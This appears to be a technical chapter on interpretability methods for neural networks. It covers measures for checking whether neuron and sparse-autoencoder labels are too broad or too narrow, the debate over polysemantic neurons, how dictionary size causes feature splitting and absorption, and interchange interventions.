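Here $\|a\|_1$ is the number of images that activate the neuron, $\|c\|_1$ is the number that fit the label, and $a\cdot c$ is the number that do both. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of images that do both divided by the number that do at least one.

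| Label | Images that fit it | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1,0,1,0,0,0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | (0,1,0,0,0,0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | (1,1,1,0,0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | (1,1,1,1,1,1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The paper treats the label as a prediction of when the neuron will fire. In this table, recall is therefore the share of the neuron's strong activations that the label covers, and precision is the share of pets that the neuron detects. Someone who thinks of the neuron as a pet detector might expect the second measure to be called recall.

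The label "animal" is too broad but still has a recall of 1, because broadening a label never excludes an image it already covered. Even "picture" would have a recall of 1. "Dog" is too narrow, but its precision is also 1 because every dog activates the neuron. A label that applied only to the first photograph would have the same precision. IoU equals 1 only when the label applies to exactly the images that activate the neuron.

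Even IoU depends on which images we use. Without the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, "animal" would score 1 on all three measures. If the pets were 98 dogs and 2 cats, "dog" would have an IoU of 0.98. So even a good measure needs plenty of images that fit the broader of two rival labels but not the narrower one.

### Testing the measures

The same researchers devised two tests for the measures themselves. In the missing-labels test, they take the correct label for a neuron and randomly delete about half of its 1s, which makes it too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they keep every 1 and randomly add about the same number, which makes it too broad. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. They ran the tests on real units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a label perfectly.

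| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passes both tests | IoU, F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Often misses labels that are too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, and correlation and rank correlation on a sample of top and random inputs |
| Often misses labels that are too narrow | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
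| Often misses both | Accuracy, rank correlation |
| Unclear | Weighted pointwise mutual information, inverse AUPRC |

The inverse measures exchange the roles of the neuron and the label. Only five of the 18 measures pass, and the researchers regard passing as the minimum for a reliable measure. They got essentially the same results when they repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories, which addresses the concern that adding labels at random is unlike replacing "pet" with "animal".

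Most of the failures involve neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 images out of 10,000, and we broaden its label to cover 10 more. Accuracy, the share of images on which the label and the neuron agree, falls only from 1 to 0.999, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. This matters a lot for sparse autoencoders, because their training encourages latents to fire rarely. For simulated neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall detected the extra labels.

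Researchers often evaluate a label by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and asking whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, so "animal" would pass for a unit that detects only pets. Some researchers add random inputs, but this doesn't help much. Correlation passes both tests on an ordinary sample, but it fails the extra-labels test when half of the sample comes from the strongest activations and the other half is random. With 25 images of each kind, the random half is unlikely to include a wolf or any other animal that isn't a pet.

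Recent work still leaves out weak activations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies the crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads several layers at once. GPT-4o judged whether each feature's description fitted a set of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The descriptions did well, with a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.92. But the test used only the tokens that activated the feature most strongly and tokens that didn't activate it at all, so the figures don't show how well the descriptions fit its weaker activity.

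Generating new inputs from the label has the opposite weakness, because it can miss that a label is too narrow. Suppose a neuron responds to pets in general but is labeled "dog". If a researcher tests it only on generated pictures of dogs and they all activate it, the label looks perfect because the test included no other pets.

The researchers also compared the measures on neurons with a known meaning, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, averaging 0.88 out of 1. IoU and F1 averaged 0.81, recall 0.67, and correlation on top and random inputs 0.66. Correlation may do better than IoU because it uses the exact strength of each activation instead of reducing it to 1 or 0.

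### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with 34 million latents on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this description, the researchers had Claude 3 Opus compare it with the text behind about 1,000 activations. Opus gave a 0 if the description was irrelevant to the text and a 3 if it cleanly identified the words that activated the latent.

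The feature's strongest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Weaker ones included activations on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the strong activations well but is too narrow for the weak ones, so the right label depends on how strong an activation must be to count.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations are less specific. They may represent low confidence that the bridge is present, or related ideas. The autoencoder may have separated the features imperfectly, or the description may be slightly wrong. Templeton and colleagues aren't very concerned about the weak activations, because strong ones affect the model's behavior most. That is a good reason to prefer the narrow label for predicting the model's output, but it is less helpful to someone using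 the latent as an alarm, who needs to know what might set it off.

They call this check specificity because it tests whether the bridge is present when the latent is active. It is close to recall in the pets table and has the same limitation. Finding out whether a label is too broad requires checking whether text that fits the label reliably activates the latent. They call this sensitivity and found it hard to measure, partly because it is difficult to generate an unbiased sample of text about a concept.

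They did make some simpler checks. The latent responded strongly to the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, so the description "the bridge's English name" is too narrow. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text, so "the bridge's name in any language" is too narrow. When they fixed the latent at ten times its maximum activity, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. If the latent stood for monuments in general, we might have expected the model to talk about a wider range of them.

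Templeton and colleagues tested several labels for another latent, which fired when a Python program misspelled the variable "right" as "rihgt". "Errors in Python" was too narrow, because the latent also fired at the same mistake in two other programming languages. "Typos" was too broad, because it did not fire at the same misspelling in ordinary English. "Typos in code" was too narrow, because it also fired when a program divided by zero. The researchers settled on "a broad variety of errors in code", but they suspect that many other latents represent particular kinds of error, so this one may not respond to every kind.

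### Automated descriptions at several levels

Researchers have begun to automate the search for a label of the right breadth. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system in which several language-model agents work on one neuron. One agent writes broad descriptions that cover as many of the strong activations as possible. Others break these into simpler parts and group the parts by meaning. A final agent tests the descriptions against the neuron's activity and rewrites them to improve precision. Starting broad makes sense because a narrow label is more likely to leave out one of the neuron's meanings.

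Other systems describe a unit at different levels of abstraction. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a system that searches medical documents. They described each feature with examples of the text that activated it, a list of its characteristic words, and a language model's summary. For one feature, the words included "bone" and "osteomyelitis", and the summary mentioned bone tissue, regeneration and remodelling.

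A language model then used each description to predict whether the feature would fire on new texts. On texts from the collection used in training, the predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the feature's activity when the model was given the summary or the word list, and 0.31 when it was given the examples. On five other collections, the correlations were 0.23 to 0.33 for the summaries and 0.14 to 0.22 for the examples. A bare list of examples fits the original evidence perfectly but helps the model less with new cases.

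The list and the summary may describe the same set of texts in different words, so comparing them doesn't show whether "bone" should have been something narrower, like "bone regeneration", or broader, like "the skeleton". The test also used only texts that activated the feature strongly or not at all, so it probably contained few near misses that would show that a label was too broad.

Five medical experts also made predictions for 30 of the most interpretable features, using one passage per feature. When Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the experts' answers, 27 of the 30 predictions were correct. In the other three cases, the experts expected the feature not to activate, but it did. If the descriptions caused these errors, they were too narrow, though three errors are too few to establish a pattern.

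### The cat-and-car neuron

A unit that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic, and it is harder to label. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron to represent unrelated things because they rarely interfere with each other.

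In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. He works at Goodfire, an AI company, and helped develop the original account. His new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review.

If every cat face and car front contains a V shape, "cat face or car front" is the narrow description and "V shape" is the broad one. The broad description avoids the "or" that gives the disjunction problem its name, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. On a test set of cat faces, car fronts and images without V shapes, both labels could have an IoU of 1. An experimenter could distinguish them by adding images of a V-necked jumper or a large V on a blank page. If neither image activated the neuron,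 "V shape" would be too broad, and the right label might mention the V's position relative to other parts, such as eyes or headlights.

### Counting a neuron's jobs

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he calls each direction a pole. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

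He acknowledges that these figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what one counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It responds to one thing if we ignore the weak activations, but if we include them, we could say it responds to several things or to one broader thing, such as "ships and technology of the Titanic's time". The figures also depend on whether we count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing or two.

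He thinks many of the remaining oddities arise when a neuron comes to detect more things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but no everyday concept covers exactly these cases. Describing the neuron as detecting "the letters iy" leaves out the phrase, and describing it as detecting "DIY" leaves out other words that contain the letters.

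Cammarata doesn't think much depends on how we count a neuron's jobs, and is more interested in why different things share a neuron. But the count matters when we choose a label. If labels can be as broad as we like, we can give every neuron a single job. A figure like 90% is informative only if the researchers also penalise labels that cover many cases to which the neuron doesn't respond.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) agree that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as a single concept. They therefore group a neuron's activations by its role in the network, based on which earlier neurons drive it and how later neurons use its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model, most neurons had either a single group or one group that mattered far more than the rest.

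Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a language model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is open to the same criticism as the tests with random images. "Bridges" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" would both do well, because random text seldom mentions any bridge. In a harder test, the model predicted the neuron's activity token by token. Replacing the real activity with these predictions recovered 73% of the performance lost by switching the neuron off. This test can penalise a broad label for predicting activity at the wrong words, but it covers only text on which the neuron is strongly active.

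Activations that look unrelated can also make sense once we know what the neuron adds to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires when the text concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel, and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". An automated description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled.

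"John" is a good label for this neuron's effect on the output, but it would be a poor predictor of what activates the neuron if most other people called John didn't activate it. A label's score on one of these is weak evidence of its score on the other, so researchers should state whether a description is meant to cover a neuron's effect or what activates it.

### The critics

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several reactions to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata replied that some readers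 had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Some older evidence also counts against him. When Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, the neurons were much harder to interpret than the latents and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. But they judged the neurons by the text that activated them, which could make even the "John" neuron look incoherent.

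Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly agrees with Cammarata for different reasons. Linsefors expects little superposition in these neurons, because too much would cause interference, but expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that carries information between layers. The Golden Gate Bridge latent came from the residual stream, so researchers may still need dictionaries to find some features even if most neurons represent only one.

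testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety. The post suggests trying gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron labelled "cooking instructions" might turn out to respond to any list of numbered steps, including those in a request for a weapon.

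inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested a different part of Goodfire's case. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, which increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. This supports describing neurons by their strong activations. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, someone who wanted to explain a single prediction could have a very large number of labels to read.

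The critique also suggests that the design of some models makes their neurons look more selective. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens in two such models with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choice depends much less on what the token is. It had also announced a study of the 90% figure but hadn't yet published it.

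A narrow label can look right when a neuron receives only some kinds of input. Suppose the router in a mixture-of-experts model sends one expert only text about chemistry, and one of that expert's neurons fires at every formula. "Chemical formula" and "any formula" fit equally well as long as the router works as usual. To tell them apart, an experimenter could feed the expert a passage of algebra that the router would have sent elsewhere.

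## How dictionary size changes the features that appear

Researchers choose how many latents to give a sparse autoencoder, and larger dictionaries tend to have narrower latents. If a dictionary has separate latents for poodles and labradors, that may reflect how the network divides up dogs or only how large the dictionary is.

### Why a larger dictionary splits a broad latent

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of several sizes on the activations of 512 neurons in a very small language model. Training balances the same two terms as before, reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty. With latent strengths $f_i(x)\ge 0$ and directions $d_i$, it minimises the average over activations $x$ of

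$$\Big\|x-b-\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i\Big\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x),\qquad \|d_i\|_2=1.$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset. Every direction has length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving the strengths and doubling the lengths of the directions.

Their dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers noticed that it responded strongly to a string that encodes six spaces. It turned out to fire on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Together, the three seemed to cover the same strings as the original latent.

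A simplified version of this case shows why the split happens. Suppose the activity for every piece of base64 is the sum of a direction $p$, which all base64 shares, and one of three equally common directions $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ for its type. All four have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If the dictionary has only one latent for base64, the squared error is lowest, at 2/3, when that latent is a broad one along the average direction. With three latents, one along each $p+c_i$, the error is zero, and one latent fires for each piece of text with a strength of $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41). A dictionary with four latents could have one for base64 in general and one for each type. The error would again be zero, but two latents would fire each time, with a total strength of 2. The sparsity penalty therefore favours leaving out the general latent even when there is room for it.

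In this example the network has a general base64 direction, $p$, because we put it there. The dictionary lacks a latent for it only because of the objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves more generally that a dictionary which fully minimises the objective never contains a latent that fires only while another is active. Such a dictionary cannot have ordinary latents for both "labrador" and "dog", because every labrador is a dog. Splitting is therefore poor evidence that a network has no general concept.

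The proof is about ideal dictionaries, but Dorrell also checked a real one for GPT-2 Small, an early language model. None of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents broke the conditions on the kind of web text used to train the dictionary, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For instance, one latent responded to stray spaces in prose, and another responded to islands and beaches in web text. In code, the first fired on all indentation, including every place where the second fired on nested indentation. The level of generality of a dictionary's latents thus depends on its training text as well as its size.

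### Whether splitting ever stops

Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, the dictionary that best meets the training objective has one latent for every distinct direction in the data, apart from inputs too close to the offset to be worth reconstructing. This is because whenever two latents with different directions fire on the same input, one new latent pointing straight at that input could reconstruct it equally well with less total strength, just as one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. Such a dictionary would be closer to a catalogue of inputs than a list of concepts. So the objective itself doesn't lead to the ideal set of "true features" that Bricken and colleagues conjectured a dictionary of unlimited size would return. They also conjectured that smaller dictionaries give a less specific summary of that set, in which case the exact size wouldn't matter much.

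Some splits seem to follow distinctions the network makes. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on "the" in mathematical writing and made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in machine learning texts, which favoured "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which favoured "quotient" and "subgroup". We would not expect the narrower latents to favour such different words if the network treated all technical writing alike.

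A larger dictionary can't always supply a narrow latent. In the basic design, a latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that one such latent can pick out a concept exactly only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's examples from everything else. Requiring several latents to fire together can isolate more concepts, but not one whose examples have other inputs lying between them. If the activity for some terriers lies between the activity for different labradors, no combination of this kind can pick out exactly the labradors. The lack of a labrador latent would then be weak evidence that the network doesn't distinguish labradors.

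### The search for basic units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any dictionary size gives the basic units of a network's activity, meaning units that are unique, leave nothing out and cannot be broken into smaller ones. They compared eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

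To find out whether the smaller dictionaries left anything out, the researchers inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the latent had added information; if it rose, the smaller dictionary already contained that information and was now counting it twice. They could mostly predict the result from how closely the new latent's direction matched that of an existing one. By this measure, 657 of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had nothing similar. A small dictionary therefore summarizes a large one coarsely and also misses some subjects altogether.

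The larger dictionaries also contained latents that combined several from a smaller one. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary could have six latents, two of which fire for a blue square, or nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary because fewer latents fire at once. The narrow description "blue square" falls under two broad ones, "blue" and "square", so the latents don't form a simple tree. Bricken and colleagues had also found that latents merged as well as split as their dictionaries grew.

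Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 latents in one dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four to represent each latent. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into entries that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words beginning with a capital E. When the language model GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's entries, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

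This is good evidence that latents share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of shared parts, because the entries accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. The Einstein latent may well have a component of its own. The entries come from another sparse autoencoder whose size someone had to choose, so they aren't basic units either. Leask and colleagues studied two small models and none of the very largest dictionaries, so their experiments alone can't rule out a size that works, but together with Dorrell's argument they give little reason to expect one. Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and keep the one that suits the task, though they have no method for predicting which it will be.

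### How absorption makes exceptions

Feature splitting can remove a broad latent. In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover, because a narrower latent activates on them instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

Suppose a network represents two properties, a parent and a child that occurs only with the parent. Their directions in the network, $p$ and $c$, are at right angles and each have length 1. The parent occurs alone with probability 0.2, and both occur with probability 0.1. One possible dictionary has latents along $p$ and $c$. The alternative has a latent along $p$ for the parent alone and a latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, also of length 1, for the two together.

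| Case | Probability | Activity | Total strength with separate latents | Total strength with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.7 | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Parent alone | 0.2 | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0.1 | $p+c$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ |
| Average | | | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The averages are $0.2\times1+0.1\times2=0.40$ without absorption and $0.2\times1+0.1\times\sqrt2\approx0.34$ with it. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, since $\sqrt2\times(p+c)/\sqrt2=p+c$, so the one with absorption has the lower total loss for any positive $\lambda$, however small. In that dictionary, the latent along $p$ is inactive in a third of the cases where the parent occurs, so "parent without the child" describes it better than "parent".

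Training can reach this result gradually. If the second latent takes over only half of the parent's direction, the average is about 0.36, so each step towards full absorption lowers the penalty. Chanin and colleagues' proof doesn't constrain the combined direction to length 1, which makes the reduction larger, with an average of 0.30. Designs that replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents may fire at once also encourage absorption, because it lets another latent fire.

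In simulations with four known properties, Chanin and colleagues found no absorption when all four occurred independently, but it appeared once one property (the child) occurred only with another (the parent). Even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 of its normal strength in cases where both were present. When the parent's strength varied, its latent fired at 0.22 or not at all in those cases. A weak activation can therefore mean that another latent represents part of the case, rather than that the property is faint.

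### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using a task whose hierarchy anyone can check, identifying a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan" begins with T, followed by a new word, and recorded the activations at that word. They trained a probe to recognise each first letter and tested it on held-out words. Then they searched a published set of dictionaries for the latents whose directions best matched the probes.

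Each letter had one or a few clearly matching latents, but in every dictionary these latents classified words less well than the probes did. In dictionaries where few latents fired at once, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. Where many latents fired at once, the letter latents missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

One latent looked like a detector of words that start with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.81 out of 1. It did not fire on the word "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Instead, a latent that responded to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms fired. This second latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe's direction as the S latent was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much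 of the S direction as the S latent would have.

The experimenters confirmed this by switching latents off. For the word "short", switching off the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than switching off any other latent. It had no significant effect when they removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe's direction before switching it off, so the latent had been supplying the information that the word starts with S.

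The words that most strongly activate the S latent all start with S, so looking at them would not reveal the gap. A probe can reveal it because the probe is trained on labelled words with no reward for sparsity, so nothing in its training favours skipping "short". The test with the latents switched off was still necessary because a probe can also find information that the model never uses. "Starts with S, except for 'short' and some other words" accurately describes the latent, but it would be a mistake to attribute the exceptions to the model.

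Chanin and colleagues then counted such gaps. They called a word absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, all of the letter's own latents were inactive, and one other latent that partly matched the probe had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the share of words correctly classified by the probe that were absorbed. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published and some of their own for two other models.

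The rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words that several latents absorbed together and words on which the letter's latent still fired weakly. It also can't cover the last layers of Gemma 2 2B, where switching off latents at the word has little effect because the model has already copied the first letter to the place where it writes its answer.

Ordinary splitting was less of a problem in this experiment. One dictionary had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. The researchers detected the split because a probe that could use both latents did much better than a probe limited to one. Combining the two latents gives a detector for L. Repairing the S latent is harder because the words it misses may each belong to a different latent.

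### Dictionaries with levels

Several remedies change the training so that broad latents survive. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, whose latents form an ordered list. A short first part of the list has to reconstruct the activations by itself, and so do longer parts, each containing the one before, up to the whole list.

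In the parent-and-child example, suppose the first part contains only the parent's latent. When both properties occur, the first part leaves a squared error of 1 if that latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. The joint case has probability 0.1, so absorption now adds 0.1 to the average error but reduces the penalty by only $0.06\lambda$. It therefore lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ is above about 1.7. In a simulation of this kind, absorption appeared in a standard dictionary but not in the Matryoshka dictionary.

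*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises later benchmark results on Gemma 2 2B, in which the Matryoshka design had much less splitting and absorption than other designs and competitive reconstruction. In the comparison in *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it again had the least splitting and absorption, but it was the only design tested that made the model's predictions worse. The evidence that the design reduces splitting and absorption is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the model's predictions.

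The design relies on the broadest concepts being the most useful for reconstructing activations with few latents. A common but narrow concept could therefore come earlier in the list than a rare but general one. Researchers also choose the number of levels and the size of each. Even when a broad concept comes early, its latent may not match it exactly. In the example, a single latent trained only to minimise the error would point about 22 degrees away from the parent's direction, towards the child's. The design also doesn't guarantee that the same broad latents will appear in another training run.

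Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the dictionary more directly. Most latents have a parent and can fire only if it does. For example, a "short" latent under "starts with S" could fire only when "starts with S" did. During training, the method moves unused latents to parents that need more children. On GPT-2 Small, the trees did about as well as Matryoshka dictionaries on splitting and absorption and reconstructed the activations more accurately, but many of the trees' latents never fired.

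A tree gives each latent at most one parent, but some concepts fit under more than one. For example, one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries had more than a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts. The latent for "the" in mathematical writing could reasonably go under "the" or under "mathematical writing".

Cao and colleagues also found that overlap alone can suggest a false hierarchy. In one dictionary, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" fired weakly whenever a latent for political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so the political latent looked like its child. Another latent fired on 20% of all words and so looked like the parent of almost every other latent. The researchers therefore also required the directions of both latents to match a probe trained on the child's cases. When we call one description of a latent broader than another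 because it covers more cases, we likewise need to check that the extra cases aren't just weak, accidental activations.

### Penalties for similar latents

Jin and colleagues keep the list of latents flat and add a penalty for pairs with similar directions. For each latent and its nearest neighbour, the penalty is the squared similarity of their directions multiplied by a measure of how strongly the two fire over a whole batch of inputs. In the example, the separate directions $p$ and $c$ have a similarity of zero, so they incur no penalty. After absorption, the directions $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ have a similarity of 0.71, so they incur a penalty.

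Jin and colleagues tested this on dictionaries of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Among the designs that didn't harm the model's predictions, theirs had the least splitting and absorption, and it also worked on two models with 8 billion parameters. Their proof that the penalty discourages absorption depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbed pairs they checked.

This method needs no levels or parents, but it assumes that latents with similar directions are redundant. A network might well represent poodles and labradors in similar directions and still treat them differently. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress such distinct features. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours, reconstruction became much worse.

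### Choosing a size by description length

We could also choose the dictionary size by description length, which earlier helped us decide between "dogs" and a bare list of photographs. In 2024, Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey proposed treating sparse autoencoders as a form of compression. To compare sizes this way, we add up the bits needed to store the dictionary, to state which latents are active and how strongly, and to correct the remaining errors, and then prefer the size with the smallest total.

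For the coloured shapes, minimising description length gives the opposite answer to the sparsity penalty. If all the combinations are equally common, naming one of three colours and one of three shapes takes $\log_2 3+\log_2 3$, or about 3.17 bits, the same as naming one of nine combinations ($\log_2 9$). But six directions take less space to store than nine, so the dictionary with separate colours and shapes gives a shorter total description. If red things were always square, blue things always round and green things always triangular, three combined latents would give an even shorter one. Minimising description length therefore means treating two properties as one when they always occur together, even if the network could tell them apart.

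The result also depends on the code. In the parent-and-child example, a code that records each latent independently takes 1.35 bits per input for the separate latents and 1.19 bits for the absorbed ones, so the absorbed latents have the shorter description. A better code records whether the parent is present, and records whether the child is present only when the parent is. This takes 1.16 bits with separate latents, and no code for the absorbed pair can use fewer. But the researcher must already know which property is the parent to write such a code.

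### When to attribute the grain to the network

Each of these remedies assumes something about how concepts fit together. Finding a tree after training a tree-shaped dictionary is only weak evidence that the network organises its concepts that way. The standard test for absorption uses first letters, where the hierarchy is known and simple. A dictionary that does well on that test may still leave gaps in a latent for deception, where nobody has a complete list of the cases it should cover.

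A latent's narrowness is evidence only about the dictionary until the same level of generality appears across dictionary sizes, with a probe, or in the model's own use of the information. For example, a dictionary for a chatbot might have a latent for requests about explosives but none for dangerous requests in general. That alone doesn't show that the chatbot distinguishes explosives from other dangers or that it lacks a general concept of danger.

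The researcher can train smaller and larger dictionaries to see whether the explosives latent stays whole, merges into a broader latent or splits into narrower ones. It also helps to vary the random seed. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries for two networks that differed only in their seeds, and the typical latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match, compared with 0.46 for the networks' own neurons. Agreement between dictionaries that share an objective is still limited evidence, because the sparsity penalty pushes all of them towards the same combinations, so agreement between different designs is more convincing.

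A probe avoids the sparsity penalty. The researcher could train one on several kinds of dangerous request, leaving out poisons, and then test it on requests about poisons and harmless questions about chemistry. If the probe separates the two, the network's activity contains something more general than explosives, even though the dictionary has no latent for it. A second probe, trained to tell explosives from other dangers, would show whether the activity also contains the narrower distinction. Both probes may succeed, since a network can represent a category and its subcategories at once.

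Neither check shows which distinction affects the chatbot's answers, and neither does a good label for the latent. Showing that takes an intervention. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network may not use a feature that people can describe well. They also report that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. From the explosives latent alone, the researcher can say that a dictionary of this size has a latent for explosives, but not that the chatbot treats explosives as a separate category.

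## Intervening to see which variable the model uses

To find out whether the chatbot treats explosives as a separate category, a researcher can change its internal activity and see how its answers change. A precise way to do this is the interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the researcher works out what each description predicts before swapping activations.

### Swapping scarlet for crimson

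The researcher runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source. They then repeat the base run with the value of a neuron, latent or direction copied from the source run, and compare the new output with the output each description predicts.

A network could learn, like the pigeon Sophie, to answer "peck" for every red chip, and one of its internal states could change when we replace a scarlet chip with a blue one. That state might record whether the chip is red, or only whether it is scarlet, while a second state handles the other reds. The network answers "peck" for the same chips either way, so its outputs on ordinary chips can't show which description is right. The numbers that make up the state may differ slightly between scarlet and crimson, but we can't tell by looking at them whether the difference affects the later layers.

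| Base chip | Source of the copied state | If the state records red | If the state records only scarlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | Blue | Stops pecking | Stops pecking |
| Scarlet | Crimson | Still pecks | Stops pecking |
| Crimson | Scarlet | Still pecks | Still pecks |
| Blue | Crimson | Starts pecking | Still doesn't peck |

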